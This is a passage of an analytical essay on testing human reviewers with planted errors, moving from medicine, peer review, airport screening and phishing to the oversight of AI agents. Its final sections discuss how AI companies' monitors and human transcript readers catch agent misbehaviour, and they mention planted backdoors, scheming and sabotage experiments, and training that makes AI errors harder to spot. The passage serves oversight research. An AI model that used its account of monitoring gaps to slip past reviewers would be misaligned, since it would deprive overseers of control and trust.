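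The miss rate could be higher or lower in clinical practice than in the simulation. The scoping review reports that in trials of drafting software with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those needed editing. Clinicians therefore probably sent unedited drafts less often than in the simulation. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients, but messages keep arriving in a real inbox, which leaves less time for each one.

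Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinics, which found that real drafts often lacked clinical context and needed a physician's corrections. That makes the simulation's 22 percent look less artificial, but missing context is a different kind of flaw. Adding a sentence may be enough to fix a reply that ignores a patient's history, whereas missing ketoacidosis may kill a child, so the rate of missing context can't be used to estimate the rate of such dangerous errors.

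### Experts and an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with more planted errors and a proper false-alarm rate. The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and gave their own scores. In a second round they saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

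Before the second round, the researchers altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. In the instructions, they warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. Eight of the altered scores later proved unsuitable as test items, which left 26 planted errors. The clean items were 80 unaltered scores within one point of the researchers' reference score.

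An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as an alarm. By that measure, the experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the clean items. With the usual formulas,

$$d' = z(44\%) - z(10\%) = -0.15 + 1.28 \approx 1.1$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.15 - 1.28) \approx 0.7$$

So the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well, but needed a lot of evidence before they objected. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on about 29 percent of the clean items. The area under the ROC curve, which uses the whole range of agreement ratings, was 0.77. A d′ of 1.1 implies an area of about 0.79 if the two underlying distributions are equally wide, so using a single threshold had little effect on the estimate of sensitivity.

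The experts caught larger errors more often. They objected to 29 percent of the scores that were off by two points, 41 percent of those off by three and 55 percent of those off by four. A four-point error is the largest the scale allows, and it means the AI gave the lowest possible score to something excellent or the highest to something terrible. The experts caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51 percent against 40).

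The catch rate probably overstates how well the experts would catch real errors, because the researchers kept only errors that someone could verify from the video itself, and real errors can require outside knowledge to spot. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, so they would presumably also have missed the mistake if the AI had made it.

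The experts made 312 judgments, but on only 26 different planted errors. If the catch rate for individual errors varies by 25 points, the margin of error is about 11 points rather than 6.

### Keeping one's own score

The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21 percent of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was right. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad AI score without acting on it.

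When an AI score is a planted error, experts are usually right to leave their own score alone. An expert who gave a video 4 points has no reason to revise that after seeing an absurd AI score of 1. Experts changed about 66 scores after seeing a planted error, and only 17 percent of those, or roughly 11 of the 312, moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. The low revision rate is more of a problem where the AI was right, because the experts could have learned from its score.

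A physician who did nothing sent the AI's error to the patient, whereas an expert who did nothing kept a judgment made before seeing the AI's. The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but very few of those errors ended up in their own scores. Most arrangements for checking AI output are closer to the physicians' case, because having people do the work themselves first loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

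The revision figures are hard to interpret because all the revisions to scores where the AI was right fell on 19 percent of the 80 items, or about 15. A revision rate of 17 percent across the 12 experts therefore means that roughly nine in ten of them revised their score on each of those items. People deciding separately would hardly ever agree this closely. The researchers mention a discussion among the experts, which may explain the pattern. Either way, the 960 decisions contain much less information than 960 independent decisions would.

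### Six real errors

Dong and colleagues could also have compared planted errors with real ones, a comparison missing from most of these experiments. Six of the 86 unaltered scores were more than one point away from the reference, so by the researchers' own standard they were real errors that the AI had made on its own. The analysis left them out because they were neither planted errors nor clean items.

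All 12 experts also rated their agreement with those six scores, which gives 72 judgments of real errors, made by the same people in the same session as the 312 judgments of planted ones. A catch rate near 44 percent for the real errors would give some support for using planted ones. Six errors are too few to be conclusive, and the person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments, so a persuasive enough AI error would have become part of the reference. Still, the researchers have released the ratings, so someone could do this check in an afternoon.

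The six also show how much planting raised the prevalence of errors. Before planting, about 7 percent of the AI's scores were wrong by this standard, compared with a quarter of the scores in the analysis. The difference affects the paper's suggestion that an expert's disagreement could signal a need for further review. In the experiment, about 59 percent of the disagreements concerned a planted error. At a prevalence of 7 percent, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, only about a quarter of the disagreements would concern a wrong score. The signal may still be useful, but the further reviewers would spend most of their time on scores that were right.

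### Manuscripts and AI drafts side by side

The results look alike at first sight:

| | People | Planted errors | Share caught | What the people knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 221 | 8 | about 25% | Four groups in five knew of the study |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | about 600 | 9 major | 29% | That the paper was part of a study |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 | 4 | about 33% | That the task was a simulation |
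| Dong and colleagues | 12 | 26 | 44% | That the AI could be wrong |

The rows should not be ranked against each other, because the people, the tasks and the difficulty of the errors all differ. The measures differ too, since a journal reviewer who doesn't mention an error may still have noticed it, while a physician who sends text containing an error has left it uncorrected, whether or not he noticed it. In all four experiments, qualified people missed more than half of the planted errors, even though most of them knew that researchers were watching. Such misses are very unlikely to be rare in ordinary work of this kind.

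These experiments are less able to show how common missed errors are. The journal experiments had many reviewers but only four altered papers between them, all medical, and the two AI experiments had 32 participants in total. The prevalence of errors was high in all four. Schroter and colleagues admit that a paper with nine major errors is worse than the BMJ would normally send out, which should have made the reviewers suspicious. Knowing about the study may also have made them suspicious, or less willing to spend time on a paper that no one would publish. The sizes of these effects are unknown, and some would increase the number of errors found while others would reduce it.

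### Whether the AI is to blame

Biro and colleagues discuss several reasons why the physicians missed errors, including too much trust in automation. Such trust may well play a part, but a miss rate of two thirds is not by itself evidence that AI makes people careless, since BMJ reviewers missed about 70 percent of the major errors in papers written by humans. An experiment would need a condition without AI to show that.

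The obvious comparison is to give other physicians the same patient messages without a draft. With the AI's draft in front of them, 15 of 20 physicians overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. If 14 of 20 also overlooked it when writing the reply themselves, that would mean the case is hard. If only 4 of 20 did, that would mean the draft caused many of the misses. The comparison also works for the blood clot, but less well for the misspelt medicine. Without a draft there is no misspelling to catch, so the researchers would have to count the mistakes that physicians make on their own.

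A condition without AI is just as necessary for crediting the AI with an improvement. In Dong and colleagues' study, the experts' average error against the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. But they were also scoring the videos for the second time and might have improved anyway. A group that scored everything twice without the AI would have shown how much scores improve with repetition alone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this. Smith similarly complained in 1997 that nobody had ever compared journal peer review with no peer review.

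A faulty draft could mislead people simply because it is a draft, whoever wrote it. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same text and varying only the name on it. Computer code suits this experiment because programmers routinely review both colleagues' work and AI output, and the same bug can be planted in either. In work published in 2024, OpenAI used bugs that people had inserted into model-written code. A company could plant bugs that pass the automated tests, tell half the reviewers that a colleague wrote the code and the other half that an AI system did, and swap the labels for the next batch. It should also include sound code under both labels, since reviewers who distrust AI might flag more of the code labelled as AI-written, whether or not it has a bug.

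Such an experiment needs more planted errors than the physicians saw. If the AI label lowers the catch rate from 50 to 35 percent, the company needs about 170 attempts under each label to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Twenty programmers could make these 340 attempts if each reviewed code with 17 planted bugs, or somewhat more to allow for differences between programmers and between bugs.

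Even a clear result would leave open whether people should use the AI. If $q$ is the share of AI drafts with a serious error, $m$ the share of those errors that the checker misses, and $e$ the share of replies with a serious error when people write them alone, then drafts let more errors through only if

$$q \times m > e$$

This leaves out errors that people introduce while editing. If the miss rate $m$ is two thirds and physicians who write their own replies make a serious error in 3 percent of them ($e$), the drafts do more harm than good when more than 4.5 percent of them contain a serious error ($q$). Researchers can estimate $m$ from planted errors and $e$ from the condition without AI, but to estimate $q$ they have to thoroughly check a random sample of real drafts.

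## Rewards, penalties and consent

The BMJ's reviewers and the physicians in the simulation had little to lose by missing a planted error. But many employers attach consequences to a catch rate, such as extra training, a bonus or a warning letter. People then have a reason to raise the rate in any way they can, including ways that don't catch more real errors.

### The economic argument

The best-known account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

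In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and attention costs the worker the same whichever task it goes to. For a reviewer, let $t_1$ be the attention spent on the kinds of error the tester plants and $t_2$ the attention spent on all other kinds. If the employer pays a salary $\beta$ plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance, the job is worth this much to the reviewer:

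$$\beta + \alpha t_1 - C(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

Here $C$ is the burden of the effort. The last term is the burden of uncertain pay, where $r$ is how much the reviewer dislikes risk and $\sigma^2$ is how much luck affects the score. Moving an hour from $t_2$ to $t_1$ leaves $C$ unchanged and earns a larger bonus. A reviewer who cared only about pay and effort would therefore stop looking for the kinds of error that are never planted, however small the bonus. Most reviewers also care about doing the job well, so the real shift would be smaller.

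Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check a report that contains equal numbers of wrong figures and missing caveats, and that spending $t$ minutes on either kind of error catches a share $1-e^{-t/30}$ of it (these numbers are invented). Spending half an hour on each catches 63 percent of both. If the tester plants only wrong figures, and the reviewer responds by spending 50 minutes on figures and 10 on caveats, the measured catch rate rises to 81 percent, but the share of all errors caught falls to 55 percent.

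Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks get harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure part of the work well. An employer can also divide jobs by how measurable they are. Planted errors can cover most of the work of checking figures, so a publisher could pay a bonus to someone who does only that and a plain salary to someone who reads for everything else.

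### Penalties at an Italian airport

The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score low on projected threats. According to Buser and colleagues, these screeners often also have to pass a recertification before they may screen bags again, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, the TSA web page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009, describes using the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training.

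In autumn 2013, the security company at an Italian airport began to punish guards who caught fewer than 80 percent of the projections in a month, by making them work unpaid extra hours or docking their pay. The top three guards got a €50 fuel voucher. At about the same time, the supplier of the X-ray equipment changed the image library. The old images had mostly shown guns, bomb parts and other dangerous objects. The new ones also included nail files and bottles of liquid, which are common in real bags.

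Guards responded by pressing the projection button for nearly every container, apart from trays with shoes or a laptop. This protected their scores, because only missed projections lowered them, but it lengthened the queue and made the scores useless as a measure of skill. The guards also thought the habit made passengers safer. One explained that she might forget about a knife while she was wondering whether a packet of sweets was a projection.

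Some guards photographed images they considered unfair, and the staff took the matter to the labour inspectorate. The company eventually replaced the penalties with two extra hours of training for low scorers, but the guards kept pressing the button for nearly everything.

This is evidence that reviewers flag more when their score has consequences, but it comes from field notes on one airport. The penalties and the new images arrived together, so the notes can't show how much each contributed. The guards taught one another to recognise new projections and tipped off colleagues who were about to miss one, but they had also done this before the penalties. Nobody measured whether they found more or fewer real weapons afterwards. There seems to be no published comparison of how well screeners detect real objects before and after an airport introduces rewards or penalties.

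Other effects remain predictions. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners who concentrate on spotting artificial-looking images might miss real threats. Reviewers might plausibly also neglect the kinds of error that are never planted, but planting one letter didn't make Becker and colleagues' students worse at finding the other. Those students had far less at stake than a guard who might lose pay.

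### Good reviewers who fail

A penalty also raises the cost of an imprecise score. Suppose every reviewer in a department truly catches 80 percent of errors, and the employer sets a pass mark of 75 percent on a test of 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 14 or fewer fails. That happens to about one reviewer in five, purely by chance. Weaker reviewers meanwhile pass by luck:

| Planted errors per test | An 80% reviewer fails | An 80% reviewer fails at least one of four tests | A 65% reviewer passes |
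|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 58% | 25% |
| 100 | 9% | 31% | 2% |
| 345 | 1% | 4% | almost never |

The test has a reliability of zero in this department because every difference between the scores is luck. Real departments have some true differences, but the example shows why decisions about individuals require a higher reliability.

The Italian threshold was open to the same objection. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average guard saw about 57 projections a month. With that many, a guard whose true catch rate was 85 percent would fall below 80 percent about one month in seven. Over a year, about five such guards in six would get at least one warning. The guards complained that the calculation ignored how much time each had spent at the screen.

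Chance can also make retraining look effective. The reviewers who fail the 20-error test score 67 percent on average, although their true rate is 80 percent. On the next test they will average 80 percent even without retraining. A manager who compares only the two scores would credit the course with this 13-point gain. To measure the course's effect, the manager could randomly assign half of the low scorers to take it at once and the rest to wait, then test both groups before the second group starts.

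A second, longer test makes the decision much fairer. If everyone who fails the first test of 20 errors gets another 80, a reviewer who truly catches 80 percent of errors will fail both tests only about one time in fifty. This takes far fewer planted errors than giving everyone 100, but it doesn't identify weak reviewers who pass the first test by luck.

### Test questions for online workers

Companies that pay people online to label images or text often mix in questions whose answers they already know. Workers who get too many of these wrong lose access to the task and sometimes their pay.

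A short test works well here because it only has to distinguish guessing from honest work. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions at random gets at least eight right about 5 percent of the time, while a worker with a true accuracy of 95 percent does so about 99 percent of the time. Distinguishing 80 percent accuracy from 75 would take far more than ten questions.

The same test question may go to hundreds of workers, while an ordinary question usually goes to a handful. Workers who compare notes can therefore work out which questions are tests, answer those carefully and guess the rest. Checco, Bates and Demartini demonstrated in 2018 how workers could automate this, but did not estimate how many do.

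Social media moderators face a related kind of scoring, in which a colleague re-checks a sample of their ordinary decisions. The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had an accuracy target of 95 percent, and that some of them tried to intimidate an auditor into changing his rulings. Unlike a planted error, a re-checked post has no answer fixed in advance, so moderators can dispute the auditor's ruling. Small samples add to the conflict because accurate moderators can miss the target by chance. If the auditor re-checks 55 posts a week, a moderator who is right 97 percent of the time will miss a 95 percent target in nearly one week in four.

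### Simulated phishing

Many office workers encounter planted errors through simulated phishing, in which their employer sends them an imitation of a fraudulent email. Those who click the link usually land on a page of advice about spotting such emails, which is called embedded training. Employers can randomly assign thousands of people to different versions, so the evidence is much better than it is for airport penalties.

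The evidence mostly shows little benefit from phishing training. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Embedded training didn't make employees more resistant, and its side effects could even make them more susceptible. Warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well.

A trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, had a similar result. It covered about 19,500 employees and ten simulated attacks over eight months. Employees who received embedded training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did no better than the rest.

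The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, compared with roughly 31 percent for one about a change in vacation policy. An employer that used the first message in spring and the second in autumn would see its failure rate rise more than fifteenfold with no change in its staff.

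Varying difficulty also complicates more favourable results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes more than 13,000 simulated emails sent during 2024, the first of them before any mandatory training, and reports that the share of successful attacks fell by half within six months. But no employee received the same email twice, and comparing employees with their own earlier results can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tests themselves. The study sensibly assigned employees at random to 30 groups, so that colleagues in the same department were less likely to discuss the same test and warn one another.

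*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) suggests why phishing tests might help even if the training doesn't. In a study at a partner company, the benefit came from periodically reminding employees that phishing exists. They rarely read the training material because they lacked time and didn't find it useful. Rewards for secure behaviour brought no improvement. Making the most susceptible employees take a course didn't help either, because their problem seemed to be attention more than knowledge.

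*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion, a 2017 study by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and university staff. Some learned to pause and pay attention to what an email was asking for, some learned further rules for spotting fraud, and a control group got no training. Ten days later, the first group was less likely to fall for a simulated email than either of the others.

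These findings don't necessarily apply to every kind of review. A course can teach a screener who has never seen bomb parts on an X-ray what they look like. But an employer who sends people for retraining after every failed test assumes they didn't know what to look for, and the phishing trials give good reason to doubt that.

Clicking is also an incomplete measure, because an employee who deletes the message unread scores the same as one who recognises the fraud and reports it, though only the report helps colleagues. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails over long periods, that their reports revealed new attacks quickly, and that the company could handle the volume. If each of 50 recipients independently has only a 10 percent chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one reports it is above 99 percent. The company is then well protected even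 though nearly all the recipients would fail an individual test of reporting.

The trials provide much less evidence about trust, because most of them count clicks, but individual incidents show how a test can damage it. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its staff a fake promise of a $650 holiday bonus and assigned security training to those who responded. It later apologised. In 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz apologised for a test email that falsely reported a case of Ebola on campus. Such a message may realistically imitate what criminals send, but readers who remember it could hesitate over a real health warning. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* used a Halloween raffle as one of its lures, which seems unlikely to do comparable harm.

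### Tests without permission

An employer has some authority over its reviewers' time, but outside researchers do not. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. They did not ask the maintainers first, and the university's ethics board had not classed the study as research on human subjects. In 2021, after a dispute over the research, the maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the university.

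The researchers explained that they had taken care to keep the flawed changes out of the kernel. They apologised and withdrew their paper. The maintainers still had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions because they no longer knew which ones they could trust. The project had never agreed to this work, and some of it fell to people who had nothing to do with the study.

The research question was legitimate, since a great many computers depend on that review. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission and given a list of every planted flaw to a few leaders who would not review the changes. They could have told the other maintainers that a test would take place within the next year. The warning might have made reviewers somewhat more careful and raised the catch rate, but the leaders with the list could have stopped a flawed change.

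Individual consent means less when an employer asks for it, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Clear notice is more useful. Before testing starts, the employer can tell staff that some items will be planted, who will see the results, how long it will keep them and what a low score can lead to. Staff also need a way to challenge an item they think is unfair, as the Italian guards tried to do with their photographs. None of this reveals which items are tests, so the tests can stay blind. An employer that collects scores for research or training and later uses them to dismiss someone has broken the agreement, even if everyone consented to the original test.

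### Scoring people or the process

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by using planted errors to score the review process and leaving names out of the results. A pooled catch rate is far more precise than one reviewer's. Reviewers also have less reason to flag everything or to hide their suspicion that an item is a test. Many misses result from things no single reviewer controls, such as too little time, unclear instructions or a faulty machine.

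A manager whose own rating depends on the team's score has an incentive to inflate it, even if the results don't name individual reviewers. The high catch rates that local staff recorded in covert tests of their own airports may be an example.

A team score can also hide a serious problem. If nine reviewers catch 85 percent of errors and the tenth catches 35 percent, the team averages 80 percent, but the tenth still misses 65 percent of the errors in work that nobody else checks. That person may need help or a different job. Individual feedback also helps reviewers who want to improve, and they can receive it privately without the employer keeping a ranking.

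A short test can identify the tenth reviewer, who has almost no chance of catching 15 errors out of 20, but it can't fairly rank the other nine. It therefore makes sense for most organisations to report team results routinely and look at individual scores only when one is extremely low. Before that score affects the reviewer's pay or job, a longer test should confirm it and someone should ask the reviewer what went wrong.

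## Testing the people who check AI agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, and its transcript is the record of what it did. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Those are one or two in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 a week, which is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million overall.

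These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, the people who read the 50 transcripts are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Published figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding transcripts from OpenAI's agents went on to further review.

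Reading so few transcripts could be enough if the software reliably picked out the worst ones and the readers recognised what was wrong. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures of varying severity in real transcripts. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review step or the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

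### Proposals for such a test

Pistillo and colleagues want governments to ask AI companies for two figures based on planted errors. The first is the share that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Testers would spread these errors across all agent activity, and might include a code change with a backdoor, which gives an intruder hidden access. The second figure covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Testers would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how often people override them.

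The precedents cited in the report are threat image projection at American airports and the test samples that clinical laboratories have to analyse. The airport precedent is closer, because the laboratories know which samples are tests.

The override measure needs sound proposals as well as flawed ones, so that testers can count false alarms. It also needs more decisions than most companies make. If a company approves a dozen large training runs a year, a tester could hardly plant more than one or two false proposals among them, and each could take up days of senior staff's time. An announced exercise would provide more data, but not about managers' everyday performance.

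There is some reason to expect poor results. Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent influenced them. The favoured option also wasn't necessarily a mistake.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, suggests testing the people who approve agents' outputs. An organisation would add known-bad outputs, artificial failures and replays of near misses to the reviewers' queue. The framework mainly concerns failures that arise when agents interact, where each output may look acceptable by itself. For example, two agents might each approve a payment for the same invoice. To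 test whether reviewers notice, a tester would have to plant both payments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors to detect declining judgement in reviewers. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. People approve one request after another until they stop reading closely, and they get less practice doing the work themselves. An organisation could respond to missed errors by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. This position paper doesn't report a trial of planted errors.

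Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can be checked in every review, whereas planted errors appear in only a few. But reviewers may also speed up because the work has become familiar, and planted errors can help show whether that is the reason or they are checking less carefully.

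### Where to plant the error

A planted error in the ordinary stream of agent activity has to pass through several steps before a person can notice it. The chance that a person catches it is

$$P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{selected, if flagged}) \times P(\text{noticed, if selected})$$

If the monitors flag 80 percent of planted errors, the filtering software passes half of those on to readers, and readers notice 80 percent of what they receive, then readers catch 32 percent of the planted errors. The share that the software passes on matters most and is the hardest to guess. If the software chose 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts at random, it would pass on 0.05 percent of the flagged errors. It is supposed to do much better than that, particularly for serious cases, but the companies haven't published how well it does.

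The table shows how the result depends on this step, with the monitors still flagging 80 percent:

| Chance that a flagged error reaches a reader | Caught, if readers notice 80% | Caught, if readers notice 60% | Errors to plant for 100 to reach a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (random choice) | 0.03% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 1,250 |
| 50% | 32% | 24% | 250 |
| 90% | 58% | 43% | about 140 |

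In the upper rows, the overall result hardly changes even when the reviewers do much worse. Pistillo and colleagues want their measure to focus on human reviewers, because reviewers are the last defence when monitors fail. Planting errors across all agent activity mostly tests the monitors instead.

The measure also needs a clearer definition of a catch. Suppose a tester plants 100 errors. The monitors flag 80 of them, the software sends 40 of those to human readers, and the readers notice 32. The miss rate is 20 percent if a flag counts as a catch even when nobody reads it, but 68 percent if a person has to notice the error. Under the first definition, the readers can't affect the score, because they see only transcripts that the monitors have already flagged. A company could avoid the ambiguity by publishing all four numbers.

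To test the readers themselves, the tester should put a transcript containing the planted error directly into their queue. Every planted error then produces a result, so the tester needs far fewer items to measure the readers' catch rate. The transcript should still go through the usual summarising software so that it looks like the others. If the summary leaves out the error and the reader normally sees only the summary, the tester should record a failure of the software, because blaming the reader would be unfair and would suggest the wrong remedy.

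Both tests are useful. A team could plant a few dozen serious errors in the stream each year to check whether they reach a reader, and others in the queue every week to check whether readers notice them. The tester could also measure how long it takes to detect the errors in the stream, because the tester knows when each one started. In one real incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

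Errors planted in an approval queue need an extra precaution, because approving a request normally triggers the action. If a tester plants a request to delete a database and the reviewer approves it, the database must not actually be deleted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that letting a failed test change a live system "converts a test into an incident". The tester can disconnect planted requests from the live system, but then the test can't show whether a rejection would have stopped the action.

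Testing the approval system itself requires a separate copy of it. The tester follows a proposed action from start to finish, checking that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, that a rejection blocks every way of carrying out the action, and that a changed action needs a new approval. The author's approval queue failed this audit. A company could therefore have excellent reviewers whose rejections don't always take effect.

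### What five planted errors a week can show

Suppose people read 50 transcripts each week, of which five contain a planted error and 45 are real. Planting errors at this rate may itself raise the catch rate by making errors more common, so the planting rate should stay constant.

The company wants to know whether its readers have got worse from one period to the next. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates in the two periods, the number of planted errors needed in each period is about

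$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a rise in the miss rate from 20 to 30 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 planted errors per period. At five a week, each period would last 58 weeks.

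Two such periods take more than two years. By then the company will probably have replaced its agents several times, and a transcript from the start of the test may look obviously old. The readers may have left too. Larger changes are much quicker to detect:

| Miss rate rises from 20% to | Planted errors per period | Weeks per period at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 290 | 58 |
| 40% | 80 | 16 |
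| 50% | 36 | 7 |

A sudden collapse in readers' performance can show up even sooner. Suppose the team investigates whenever readers miss three or more of the week's five planted errors. With a normal miss rate of 20 percent, they will miss that many by chance about one week in 17. If the miss rate rises to 50 percent, they will do so every other week on average. At 30 percent, they will do so only about one week in six, so the rule is poor at detecting gradual decline.

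Reacting to every miss would be much worse. With five planted errors a week, readers who catch 80 percent of errors will miss at least one in about two weeks out of three, even if their judgement hasn't declined. The breaks and retraining that Mitchell and colleagues propose should therefore depend on a series of results. Collecting such a series for each reader would be slow, because several readers share the five errors.

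The problem is smaller for people who approve agents' actions all day. If someone handles 200 requests a day and one in 50 is planted, they see four planted errors a day and reach 290 in about 15 working weeks. But approving an action is often easier than reviewing a long transcript, so the result wouldn't apply to people who review transcripts.

Companies with few reviews could pool their results. Five companies that each planted five errors a week would reach 290 in 12 weeks. Pooling works well if reviewers everywhere are getting worse for the same reason, such as longer and more complicated transcripts, but badly if the problem is confined to one company. Suppose the miss rate at one of the five doubles from 20 to 40 percent and the others stay the same. The pooled rate rises only from 20 to 24 percent, which takes about 1,700 planted errors per period, or 67 weeks, to detect. The company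 could detect the change from its own results in 16 weeks.

Using harder planted errors makes a decline in reviewers' skill a little easier to detect. If a decline multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor for every error, one that raises the miss rate from 20 to 30 percent on some errors would raise it from 50 to 63 percent on harder ones. Detecting it would then take about 220 planted errors instead of 290. Using errors that are too easy has a much larger effect in the other direction. For errors that reviewers normally miss 5 percent of the time, the same decline would raise the miss rate to only 8 percent, and detecting it would take about 900 planted errors. Harder errors are useful for tracking changes in skill, but not for estimating how many real errors reviewers miss.

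The most useful option is probably to read more transcripts. If people read 250 a week and one in ten was still planted, the company would get 25 results a week and finish each period in 12 weeks. Readers would also see 225 real transcripts a week instead of 45. If each transcript takes half an hour, the additional 200 would take 100 hours a week, or the work of between two and three full-time people.

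That seems affordable for a company with tens of thousands of agents, but suitable people may be scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers who already hold up the work will be under pressure to read less rather than more.

### Counting defects that come to light later

The defect records that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes would also show whether someone discovered each defect during review, after review but before the output went into use, or after it went into use. For each level of severity, the company would publish the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery. It would compare outputs that received different amounts of human review.

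This measure uses real AI errors, but some may take years to discover, especially in a scientific analysis, and experts may disagree about whether they are errors. According to the paper, current methods of finding defects may also work better on human errors than on AI errors. A count based on those methods would then make reviewers look best on the errors they find hardest to catch.

Comparing levels of review can also mislead, because companies are likely to review risky work more closely. Closely reviewed outputs may therefore contain more defects even if the review works. For a fair comparison, the company would randomly assign some outputs to a second, more thorough review. Recent work also tends to look better than it is because people have had less time to find its defects, so the company should compare outputs at the same age, such as six months after review.

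The two methods are most useful together, because later discoveries can reveal that the planted errors are too easy. Suppose reviewers caught 80 real defects in a batch of outputs, and another 40 came to light over the following year. The reviewers missed at least a third of the real defects, and more if some remain undiscovered. If they missed only 20 percent of the planted errors, the test overstated how well they catch real defects.

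The paper separately proposes controlled experiments in which an AI model follows instructions to sabotage research, insert backdoors or manipulate test results. The company would report the share of these attempts that its oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. The experiments have to run in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The paper acknowledges that they don't quite measure oversight during ordinary work.

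### Errors that no tester would think of

The main objection to planting errors is that AI agents may make errors unlike any that people plant. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It argues that the agents' research could contain serious undetected errors even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

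Their example of an unfamiliar mistake is an agent that uses the name "scheming_test.py" for a file that tests whether another AI model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. The model could infer from the file name what the test is for, which would spoil the result. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not look for it and a tester may not plant it. It is easy to correct once someone points it out, but the next unfamiliar mistake may be different.

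Training can make an AI agent's remaining errors harder to catch. Developers often train AI models to produce work that people approve of, and people can't penalise errors they don't notice. The result could resemble the earlier software example, in which a first round of testing reduced 50 easy and 50 hard errors to 5 easy and 45 hard ones. If training did the same to an agent's errors, the agent would make half as many, but 41 would still escape the reviewers, compared with 50 before. Reviewers would catch 18 percent of the real errors, down from 50 percent, but would still catch 50 percent of planted errors if those kept the original mixture of easy and hard. In software this problem arises late in a project, but with AI agents it can arise before anyone has reviewed the work.

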